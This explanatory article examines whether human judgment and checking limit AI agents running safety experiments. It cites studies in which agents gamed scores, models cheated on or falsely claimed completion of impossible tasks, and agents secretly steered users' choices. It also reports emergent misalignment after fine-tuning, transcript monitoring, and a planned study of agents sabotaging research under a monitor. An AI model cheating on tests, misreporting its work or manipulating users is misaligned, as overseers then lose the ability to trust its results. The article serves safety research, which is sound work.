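# Human judgment and verification as the bottleneck when AI agents run safety experiments

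## What does it mean for an AI agent to run a safety experiment?

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of this research relies on experiments, which are empirical tests of how an AI system behaves, why it behaves that way, or whether a safeguard works. For example, to test whether a language model deceives its users, a researcher sets up a situation in which the model could do so, records what happens, and compares the results with those of another model. Until recently, people did nearly all the work in such experiments, but AI agents now do a growing part of it.

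An agent is a language model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can carry out many steps without a person intervening. The model receives a goal and a description of its tools, which in research are usually a command line, a file system, web search and some computing hardware. It writes a command, the program executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command based on that output. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or a limit on time or money stops it. With an early chatbot, the user had to copy out the code, run it and paste the error message back in.

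In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of these systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. This broad definition covers a program that only proposes ideas as well as one that goes from idea to finished manuscript, so "an agent ran the experiment" can mean quite different things. Making that statement precise requires going through a project stage by stage.

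### A running example

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, which means they trained a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

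Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fine-tune an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on bad financial advice and report whether it then misbehaves on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The project has eight stages.

1. Scoping turns a vague concern into a question that an experiment can answer, with a statement of what would count as an answer. Here the concern is that narrow training might spoil a model's general conduct, and the question is whether this model gives harmful answers more often after the training than before.
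2. Design settles the training data, the test questions, the comparison models and the measure.
3. Coding produces the scripts that train the model and question it.
4. Running means launching the training job and collecting the answers.
5. Analysis turns thousands of answers into rates and charts.
6. Checking asks whether the numbers are right and support the claim. A script might, for instance, have questioned the original model by mistake.
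7. Interpretation asks what the numbers mean: a general fact about training, or a quirk of one model and two dozen questions?
8. The last stage is the decision about what to do next, such as trying a larger model or dropping the line of work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead sorts AI research and development into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. None of the six categories is specifically for checking, so the longer list is more useful for asking who checks what.

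### The choices inside the request

The researcher's request fits in one sentence, but it leaves several decisions to the agent, and most of them can change the result.

The kind of bad advice in the training data can affect how much a model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several domains, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misbehaviour than the obviously wrong ones. The format of the data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes tests that kept the content of a dataset fixed and recast the prompts, for example as code. In a Qwen model, the internal change that accompanied misalignment after training on bad medical advice was much closer to the change after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences (a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the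 same direction) than to the change after training on medical advice in code format (0.46). An agent that generates its own dataset has to pick a format, even if nobody specified one.

The next choice is the grader. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 or 100 answers to every test question, and their largest set has 1,414 questions, so one model produces at least 70,000 answers. That is too many for people to read, so a second language model scores them against a written rubric that defines misbehaviour. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an answer is misaligned if the model maliciously aims to hurt people or gain control over them, or if it encourages lawbreaking or unethical conduct. A model that merely expresses a wish for more power does not count. A researcher who worries chiefly about power-seeking AI might well choose a different definition. Wang and colleagues also read a sample of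 high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned, to confirm that most of those answers met their definition.

The grader gives each answer a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a common rule that counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes gibberish. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) usually uses a threshold of 70 on a misalignment score, and also reports its main evaluation at thresholds from 50 to 90. The absolute rates changed with the threshold, but the before-and-after pattern held across models and tasks. The claim that a model misbehaves more after training can therefore hold even when a different threshold would change the reported percentages.

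Results can also vary by chance. A random seed is the number that sets the random parts of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Wang and colleagues trained with three seeds, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports the mean of three runs. Three runs will often reveal an inconsistent effect, but they give only a rough idea of how much it varies. Too few test answers can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues compared several learning schedules (plans for how strongly the model adjusts at each point in training), looking for one that gave better behaviour at the same or lower training error. The largest apparent advantage shrank as they enlarged the evaluation sample, so an agent that stopped at the small sample could have reported it as a discovery.

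Finally, the agent needs something to compare its model with. A comparison with the original model alone cannot separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues therefore trained matching models on correct advice, and those did not become misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained on answers that people had posted to an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers made the model misbehave broadly, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. An agent that compared the model trained on downvoted answers only with the original might have attributed the whole change to bad content.

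### Who now does which stage

Agents can carry out the middle of the list with limited help. Coding is the clearest case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI company's account of its own work, credits its model Claude with more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Agents can also run experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which five agents work in parallel on one fault, such as deception. Each agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour on one processor, and sends the model to a separate evaluator for scoring, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

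Public evidence on analysis is more limited. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's agent use by Epoch AI's categories and reports that use grew in every category, including analysis, between January and August 2026. This growth does not show how good the analysis is.

Agents now do some of the design. In an April 2026 Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

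Automated systems also do part of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed code changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that such review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. In Chen and colleagues' system, one monitor reads each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compares the code with the agent's written description of it. These checks are useful for code, but they do little to show whether an experiment supports the claim that someone draws from it.

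People still do most of the scoping and interpretation. OpenAI says that its people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe an early stage of automation in which people judge how far a result holds outside the experimental setting and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. They add that the agents' own tasks appear clear-cut but involve many small judgment calls. The choices in the running example are judgment calls of this kind.

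People still decide what to do next, though agents have begun to offer competent suggestions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, then asked its models to propose a next step. A Claude grader, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's proposal to the human's choice in 64% of cases. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, this figure doesn't show whether agents generally choose better than researchers. Agents also don't yet work alone over a whole project. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, but under human supervision, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

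### The basic terms

A task is verifiable if a program can score its success against a measure fixed in advance, such as whether the model's training error falls below a stated value. A fuzzy task has no such measure, so someone has to judge the outcome. For example, someone has to judge whether misbehaviour on two dozen unusual questions reveals anything about how the model would treat a bank's customers. Bowkis and colleagues call the first kind "crisp" and place tasks on a spectrum between the two. Measuring the misbehaviour rate in this example falls between them, because a program computes the rate, but only after someone has written the rubric and picked the threshold.

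Judgment, which researchers also call research taste, means deciding which questions matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. For example, it takes judgment to see that the chemistry result, where even well-liked answers did some damage, deserves a follow-up before anyone pays for a larger model.

Verification, or checking, means establishing whether a reported result is correct and supports the claim made from it. In the example, a checker would confirm that the answers came from the fine-tuned model and ask whether the comparison models justify the words "because of the bad advice". Both tasks are easier with good provenance, a record of the code, data, model version, settings and run that produced each number. Such records are often incomplete. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds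 or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

Reproducing an experiment means rerunning the original code on the original data, with the same random seeds, to see whether the same numbers come out. Agents have become good at this. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers when given the code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems scored roughly 20% on it in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. However, a reproduction also repeats any flaws in the original design, such as a badly chosen threshold.

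Independent replication tests the same claim again with newly written code, new data or both. Wang and colleagues generated new insecure code, added other domains, applied a stricter grader, and saw the original effect again. Their replication was only partly independent because they used GPT-4o, as Betley and colleagues had, and took their 44 test prompts from that earlier work. If those prompts are misleading, they mislead both teams. Such shared mistakes are called correlated errors: two researchers or reviewers tend to make them together, so the second does not catch what the first missed.

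Metric gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. In the running example, an agent might try one grader after another until the effect appeared, and report only the last one's result.

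Many researchers and laboratories now claim that human judgment and verification are the bottleneck in agent-run safety research, meaning they limit the output of the whole process. On this view, a team that adds agents will produce more reports but learn little more unless it also increases its capacity to choose questions, check results and interpret them.

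## Why would human judgment and checking become the limit?

The claim that people limit agent-run safety research rests on a short argument:

1. Agents make execution cheap. They write the code, run the experiment and draft the report while using very little human time.
2. Scoping and checking still take people many hours, and those hours do not fall at the same rate.
3. Nobody can rely on a result that no one has checked.
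4. Therefore the hours that people have for scoping and checking cap the number of results a team can trust, however many agents it adds.

Human judgment and checking become the limit only if nothing else constrains the research first. A team might lack computing power, its agents might not be good enough, or its institution might be unable to use the research. Some people argue for each of these alternatives.

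### Where the argument comes from

This worry predates today's research agents. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) forecast how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work to all of it. One reader commented that people would hand all AI research over to AI systems only if they trusted them very highly. The reader wrote that as AI improved, what it still could not do would increasingly be to "produce an output that a human trusts enough not to need to review".

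The person who replied, apparently Davidson, agreed that checking might be the last task left to humans and that a lack of trust could plausibly delay full automation. But the forecast was about when AI could do all the research, and a company might have such AI without trusting it enough to use it that way. The respondent also suggested easier ways to establish trust, such as splitting the work into narrow tasks or having different AIs check each other, and warned that companies might go ahead without trusting the AI at all.

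A researcher interviewed in 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) raised the related problem that a vast number of AI researchers at one company might create work for each other, "all having to review each other's pull requests" (proposed changes to shared code). Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, calls the distance between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the "verification gap".

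### One project: Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind the argument comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part limits the gain. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply the same law to AI companies. It is usually written as:

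speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speedup is the old total time divided by the new total time. Here, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the factor by which it gets faster.

For example, a project might take 100 hours, with 20 for scoping, 50 for execution and 30 for checking. If an agent cuts execution to 1 hour, p is 0.5 and s is 50. The formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.01), or about 1.96, so the project takes 51 hours. Even if execution took no time, the speedup would only be 2, because scoping and checking would still take 50 hours.

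This calculation assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, but checking may take longer when an agent writes the code. The researcher has to find shortcuts they would already know about if they had written it themselves. If checking doubles from 30 hours to 60, the project takes 20 + 1 + 60 = 81 hours, and the speedup falls to about 1.23. If checking grew to 79 hours, the agent would save no time.

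The doubling is an illustration, but there are reasons to expect some increase. Mo points out that a researcher can question a human colleague, who has a reputation to lose, while an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its result. She also cites an evaluation of two automated research systems in which the evaluators could not find the flaws from the final papers alone. They needed the code and the logs of the whole process, which take longer to read than a paper.

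The same arithmetic shows why a company would want to automate the checking next. Suppose it first cuts the 50 hours of execution by a factor of fifty, then does the same to the 30 hours of checking, and finally to the 20 hours of scoping. The overall speedup rises from 1.96 to about 4.6 and then to 50. Pistillo and colleagues argue that these growing gains, together with competition between companies, will push them to hand over review and eventually decisions to AI. Removing people from a stage removes the delay they cause, but it doesn't by itself make the results trustworthy.

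Amdahl's law also assumes that more of one stage cannot make up for less of another. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses this assumption in a 2026 post on AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. He argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. A commenter calculated that output can at most double when the other work takes up half the time, as in the 100-hour project. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and his conclusion.

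When agents make experiments easy to run, extra runs can replace some human judgment. A researcher who is unsure which threshold should count as misbehaviour can have an agent try five instead of choosing one. If the conclusion is the same for all five, the choice doesn't matter much. Human judgment is therefore a less strict limit than the formula suggests, although someone also has to read the output of the extra runs.

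### Many projects: the backlog

Agents can work on dozens of projects at once, but each project in the example still needs 50 hours of human work. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year can finish at most 40 such projects, up from 20, however many agents are running.

The limit is easiest to see with someone who only reviews. The number of results that this person can clear in a week is

checked results = the smaller of N and H/c

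where N is the number of results that agents deliver, H is the reviewer's weekly hours and c is the hours needed per result. With 40 hours a week and 5 hours per result, the reviewer clears 8. If the agents deliver 8, everything gets checked. If they deliver 20, the reviewer still clears 8, and the other 12 join a backlog. After ten weeks the backlog holds 120 results, which would take 15 weeks of full-time work to clear.

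A team in this position can discard results, check a sample, or trust some without reading them. To compare these options, suppose 2 of the 20 results contain a serious error.

Discarding means reading 8 results and throwing 12 away. This protects the team's standard for accepting results, but it wastes the computing power used on those 12, and somebody has to pick the 8. Errors often produce striking results, so the obvious method, picking the most striking ones, can favor flawed work. If both flawed results are among the 8, the reviewer spends 10 of the week's 40 hours on them and ends up with 6 sound results, assuming the review catches the errors.

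With sampling, the reviewer checks 8 of the 20 results at random and accepts the rest if those 8 look good. The chance of missing both flawed results is 12/20 × 11/19, or about 35%. If the reviewer finds one, they have reason to doubt the whole batch but still don't know where the other is. Sampling is much better for estimating how often agents make mistakes than for finding a particular mistake. Mo therefore recommends human inspection of random samples and flagged items only as a middle tier, between automated checks of everything and full review of high-stakes claims.

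AI companies already read only a small share of their agents' transcripts when they monitor for misbehaviour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts. Agents therefore produce far more than people can read, although these figures concern harmful behaviour and don't show how carefully the company checks its scientific results.

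If a reviewer trusts the results without reading them, all 20 get through, including both errors. This can be hard for others to spot, because the approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the results. Pistillo and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers will either approve results unread or pass the review on to more agents. They cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Whether passing the review to other agents is any better depends on what those agents catch, which a later section discusses.

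The figure of 5 hours per result may be too low when there are many results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment combines many results, which may share assumptions, methods or the same underlying model. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, a team that treats them as independent can become far too confident. Somebody therefore has to check the results against each other. There are 28 possible pairs among 8 results and 190 among 20, so this work can grow much faster than the number of results. A good reviewer could skip some pairs, but would have to know which ones matter.

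### How strong are the premises?

The best-supported claim is that carrying out experiments now takes little human time, at least when the experiments are well defined. In the figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Both figures come from the companies and measure activity, not whether the experiments were sound. Someone also still has to pay for the processors when an agent launches a hundred training jobs.

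The claim that scoping and checking will continue to take a lot of human time has weaker support. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They thought that analysis required high reliability and deep reasoning about new situations, and that debugging was easier to hand over, partly because a fix is easier to verify. Planning the direction of research took relatively little of their time but mattered a great deal to the outcome, so a stage's share of the hours may understate how much it can limit a project.

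Mo estimates how much the gap between agent output and human checking could grow. She takes METR's finding that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, assumes that human checking capacity stays constant, and concludes that the gap could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The arithmetic is right, since five years contain between 8 and 15 such doublings. But a task twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as many claims to check. The estimate also assumes that reviewers' tools won't improve in those five years. It is reasonable to expect output to grow faster than checking, but the size of this estimate deserves little weight.

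The third premise, that nobody can rely on an unchecked result, is too strong for everyday research. The cheating that Chen and colleagues found was rare enough that a team that only wants a rough ranking of ideas could tolerate it. Agents behave much worse when a task has no honest solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and another test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. These aren't typical error rates, but a researcher doesn't always know in advance whether a research question has an honest solution.

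The premise is much stronger when somebody will use the result to decide whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues observe that most sciences survive bad judgment because later work corrects it. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In safety research, the correction may come too late. If an overly optimistic assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous model, people may discover the mistake only when the model causes the harm that the research was supposed to prevent.

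### Computing power

Computing power (compute) is the main other candidate for the bottleneck. Forethought, a research organisation, published interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give the company 900 times as much intellectual labour while compute grew at its usual rate. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be only about 2 to 20 times as fast, with a great deal of uncertainty. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute.

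Amdahl's law shows roughly what these guesses imply. If labour becomes 900 times faster but the whole process only twice as fast, about half of the original time must have gone into something that faster labour cannot shorten. For a twentyfold speedup, the figure is about 5%. The researchers' disagreement is therefore largely about how much of AI research is waiting for machines.

The interviews are weaker evidence against a human bottleneck than they first appear. In the imagined company, each AI copy has the same skills as the employee it replaces, including choosing questions and checking results, so judgment is already abundant. Compute could plausibly be the next limit there, but that doesn't show what limits research while people still do the judging. The interviewers also spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, about research to make AI more capable, not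 safer.

Safety experiments often need less compute. One interviewee said that fine-tuning uses quite a small fraction of compute and is limited more by talent. The bad-advice experiment is a fine-tuning project, and the training runs in Chen and colleagues' system were small too. Interviewees also said that coding time usually holds up small experiments, and agents have now greatly shortened it.

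Compute matters more when a team needs to know whether a result holds at full scale. One interviewee noted that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-2, an early language model, even though it helps its much larger successors. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors ran into a related problem at production scale. A team could therefore run short of reviewers while exploring ideas and of compute when confirming them.

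Scarce compute also makes good judgment more valuable, because scoping experiments well is one way to get more out of the same processors. Another interviewee suggested defining a bug broadly enough to include running an experiment and only then realising that the question was misguided. They thought avoiding such mistakes would save significant effort.

### Agents' remaining lack of ability

A simpler explanation is that agents are not yet good enough. Owen's interviewees listed reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty as obstacles. Some of their forecasts have proved wrong. Only two of the eight expected agents to write and run experiments from a plain-language description within five years, but agents were doing so about two years later. Their ranking of the stages has been more accurate, since agents took over coding well before scoping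 or interpretation.

Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory calls AI's capabilities "stubbornly jagged" (Fortune, 2026), meaning they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, and complex work still depends on people to direct AI systems and catch their errors.

If the real limit is what AI can do, the bottleneck may not last. Davidson used to worry more that AI might automate 90% of tasks and then stall on the rest. He came to think that AI capable of 90% would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the remaining 10% would soon follow.

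This reassurance works if the last tenth consists of tasks that agents do badly, but better agents won't be enough if it consists of work that agents do well and people can't confirm. Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one. It will waste fewer runs, but a reviewer who can't tell the good reports from the bad ones still has to spend 5 hours on each. The review gets shorter only if the team has evidence that the new model deserves more trust.

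The clearest evidence of agents' ability comes from tasks that were already easy to check, where such evidence is least needed. Chen and colleagues caution that their results cover alignment tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that useful automated alignment research depends on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers, not AI ability, are the main bottleneck. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that progress in alignment depends mainly on how capable AI is and will therefore keep pace with the risks from more capable AI. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen within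 a critical period of 6 to 12 months, which the paper considers a serious error.

This view overlaps with the argument about human checking, since people with the skill, time and standing to review research are surely part of an institution's capacity. The two problems differ in how quickly they can be fixed. If a team merely lacks reviewer hours, it can hire a second reviewer and clear 16 results a week instead of 8. If it has no agreed standard of evidence, or nobody with the authority to delay a release, a second reviewer may change very little. Building an institution is also likely to take longer than 6 to 12 months. But the paper argues for a position and does not measure the effect of each barrier, so it gives a reason not to count only reviewer hours, but does not prove that they are not the limit.

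### How to tell the limits apart

A team cannot identify its bottleneck from its overall speed. Suppose 30 of the 50 hours of execution in the 100-hour project are a training job that no agent can shorten. An agent cuts the other 20 hours to 1, and checking stays at 30. The project takes 20 + 31 + 30 = 81 hours, the same as when checking doubled. The speedup is 1.23 in both cases, but the bottleneck is different. When compute is the limit, people work for 50 hours and wait for machines for the other 31, whereas when checking is the limit, they work for 80 hours while the machines sit idle.

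The better test is to see what piles up, then add one resource at a time and count the sound results.

| Suspected limit | What piles up | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Human checking | Finished results that nobody has read | More reviewer hours, with the same agents and processors |
| Compute | Experiments waiting for a processor | More processors, with the same reviewers |
| Agents' ability | Failed runs and flawed reports that reviewers send back | A better model, with the same reviewers and processors |
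| Institutions | Sound results that never affect a decision | Changes in standards or authority, more than extra staff or better models |

Anthropic has described human review as a bottleneck in its own work, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input". That figure is consistent with a shortage of human attention but doesn't establish one, because a session left open overnight is also waiting for input and may not delay the project. The figure also doesn't distinguish agents that need a result checked from agents that need their next instruction.

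The effect of adding a better model is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The number of sound results might increase because fewer runs fail, because reviewers need less time for each report, or both. A team would have to record the hours per review to know which.

Above all, the count has to cover sound results, not just approved ones, because a team can double its approvals by reading half as carefully. To detect this when people sign off on agents' proposals, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting some flawed proposals and recording how many the reviewers reject. The same method would work for experiments. If approvals rise from 8 a week to 20 while reviewers catch the same share of planted errors, the team has relieved its bottleneck. A sharp fall in that share would mean that the reviewers are checking less carefully.

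## Where do researchers say their time now goes?

The 20, 50 and 30 hours in the 100-hour project are made-up numbers. To get real figures, someone would have to follow safety researchers for several weeks and record how long they spend choosing questions, waiting for runs, reading results and checking them, both with and without agents. The evidence from METR and the AI companies consists only of a role-playing exercise, company statements, several surveys and one study of activity logs. Most of it covers how much faster people work, with little on how much they check.

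Speed is a poor measure of how well researchers check an agent's work, because skipping a check also saves time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "time saved". On the stopwatch view, it is what a clock records, while on the ledger view, it is the difference in time between two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the output. If a researcher accepts an agent's analysis unread and a colleague later spends an afternoon finding the mistake in it, the researcher has saved time on the stopwatch view, but the ledger view also includes the colleague's afternoon.

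Lijo also models the effect of trusting the AI too much. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, and let m be the factor by which a worker over-trusts the AI, so m is 2 for someone who thinks it makes half as many errors as it does. An over-trusting worker looks faster than one who checks the optimal amount, but loses a net κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes by comparison. If κ is 60 minutes and m is 2, the worker stops checking about 42 minutes early, but the extra errors they miss lead to 60 minutes of lost time on average, for a net loss of about 18 minutes. At m = 4, the net loss is about 97 minutes. These results come from a simple model, not measurements, but they show why we can't tell from a report of faster work alone whether anyone checked enough.

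### Simulated: two days with much better agents

In March 2026, Kwa ran a two-hour exercise at METR to find out what would limit researchers if their agents were far more capable. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their current priorities, but pretended to have agents with a 200-hour time horizon. Such an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours. Agents available in February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected it to reach 200 hours in another 12 to 18 months.

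The imagined agents succeeded on half of verifiable 200-hour tasks and 80% of verifiable 40-hour tasks. When work was harder to verify, Kwa, as game master, decided how well the agents had done. The rest of the world had February 2026 technology, so the players still had to wait for emails and outside reviewers.

The game covered two simulated days in four turns. In each turn, the players held a five-minute meeting, then took ten minutes to act out five hours of work, recording their own and their agents' actions in a shared spreadsheet. Most players estimated an uplift of 3 to 5 times, meaning they had done one to two weeks of February 2026 work in two days.

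The horizon had grown about 17-fold, so even by the players' own estimate, speed rises much more slowly than capability. Kwa calculates that a threefold uplift would make speed proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.39, so doubling the horizon would make people only about 31% faster. He puts little weight on the estimate because the players may have overestimated how much they would have finished.

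He observed that the players spent all their time understanding the results when a task was comfortably within the agents' abilities, and all their time checking the work when it was near the limit. One player, Nate Rush, had his agents improve METR's infrastructure for collecting human data on the first day, and on the second was fully occupied just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Another, Tom Cunningham, divided his time between writing down what he wanted and giving feedback on what came back. The players also stopped thinking an idea over for days before trying it, because an agent could build a first version in a couple of hours. It then became harder to set priorities and keep track of parallel projects.

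However, nobody in the exercise read a real result. The agents' output was a line in a spreadsheet, so a player who allowed an hour to check it was guessing. The scenario also assumed that execution took almost none of the players' time, so other work was bound to fill the day. The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced evaluators expect that work to be, but it can't show how many hours it would take.

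### The imagined 42-day project

Kwa also sketched a timetable for a future METR paper on whether AI agents can use a shared scratchpad to sabotage research while a monitor watches them. He imagined about 42 days from the first idea to publication, with only about 8 hours of agent work, not counting the time to run the tests. The agent would spend three of those hours writing the tasks and setting up the infrastructure, which would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. The other steps fall into four groups, and their days add up to more than 42 because some overlap.

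| What the project waits for | Imagined steps |
|---|---|
| The researcher | 2 days to design the study, 3 to repair broken tasks, 2 to read what the models did, 2 to write it up |
| Leaders and the AI lab | 2 days for provisional approval, 5 for internal review, 14 for the lab's review, 3 for more internal review |
| Machines | 5 days to test public models, 10 to fine-tune some of them, 2 for the remaining tests |
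| Other people outside the team | 6 days for contractors to validate a sample of the results, 10 for access to an unreleased model |

Kwa describes a ratio of well over 100 to 1 between the time taken by the bottlenecks and the time the agents spend working. The ratio is based on about 1,000 hours of elapsed time, including nights and weekends (42 days × 24 hours = 1,008 hours), not 1,000 hours of human labour. The researcher works on the project for about nine days. The reviews after the write-up take 22 days, during most of which the researcher is free to do something else.

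This makes the sketch weaker evidence for a shortage of reviewer hours than it looks. A person who takes two weeks to answer may spend only an afternoon reading. The lab might also read a paper mainly to protect confidential information, which would delay publication without verifying the result. Kwa expects people to adapt by running several projects in parallel, until switching between them becomes too inefficient. This would let a team keep working while it waits for a review, but it wouldn't reduce the hours the reviewer has to work.

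Cunningham suggests shortening the wait by having agents include with every draft their best guesses at the comments particular colleagues would make and the results of surveys or benchmarks not yet run. The author could then revise several times before asking a person to look. Whether this saves reviewers any time depends on how accurate the guesses are, which the exercise did not test.

### Self-reported: what AI companies say about their own staff

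The companies have real agents and real projects, but they publish few figures on checking. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its employees' work with highly capable models had produced far more new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Human code review had already become a bottleneck in engineering, and Anthropic gave this surplus as an example of a bottleneck elsewhere. The surplus could mean that people can't decide which ideas are worth pursuing, or that the company lacks the processors or staff to pursue ideas it already knows are good.

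Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers overestimate such gains. If staff do produce four times as much and each result takes as long to check as before, checking everything would take four times as long, but estimates of output don't measure how much time people actually spend checking.

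OpenAI's figures come from usage records rather than memory. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. This ratio is lower than the 5.7 Pistillo and colleagues give, but before June agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

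Running time is a weak measure of how much people have to read. An agent that watches a training job overnight adds a full agent-workday but may produce only one line of text, while a twenty-minute dataset analysis may produce a report that takes all morning to check. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

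The finding that people intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours comes closer to measuring human attention. But an intervention is something a person does to steer the agent during the task, and it could take ten seconds or an afternoon. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks are likely to include many of the results that are hardest to check, so the figure is least informative about the work where checking should take longest.

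Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and worked on improving other systems instead. Agents seem to have taken over some of the troubleshooting, which saves time for both the researchers who needed help and the people who gave it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, but it published no breakdown of their hours.

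### Self-reported: surveys of technical workers and scientists

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 48 founders and managers. It asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their leadership (value). The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

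The gap arises partly because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. METR gives the example of an academic who has AI build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up 10% of the working week and AI speeds up nothing else, the average speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but the academic's research may hardly have benefited. A bottleneck in checking could also make speed grow faster than value, because results that pile up unchecked are of little use, but the survey does not separate the two explanations.

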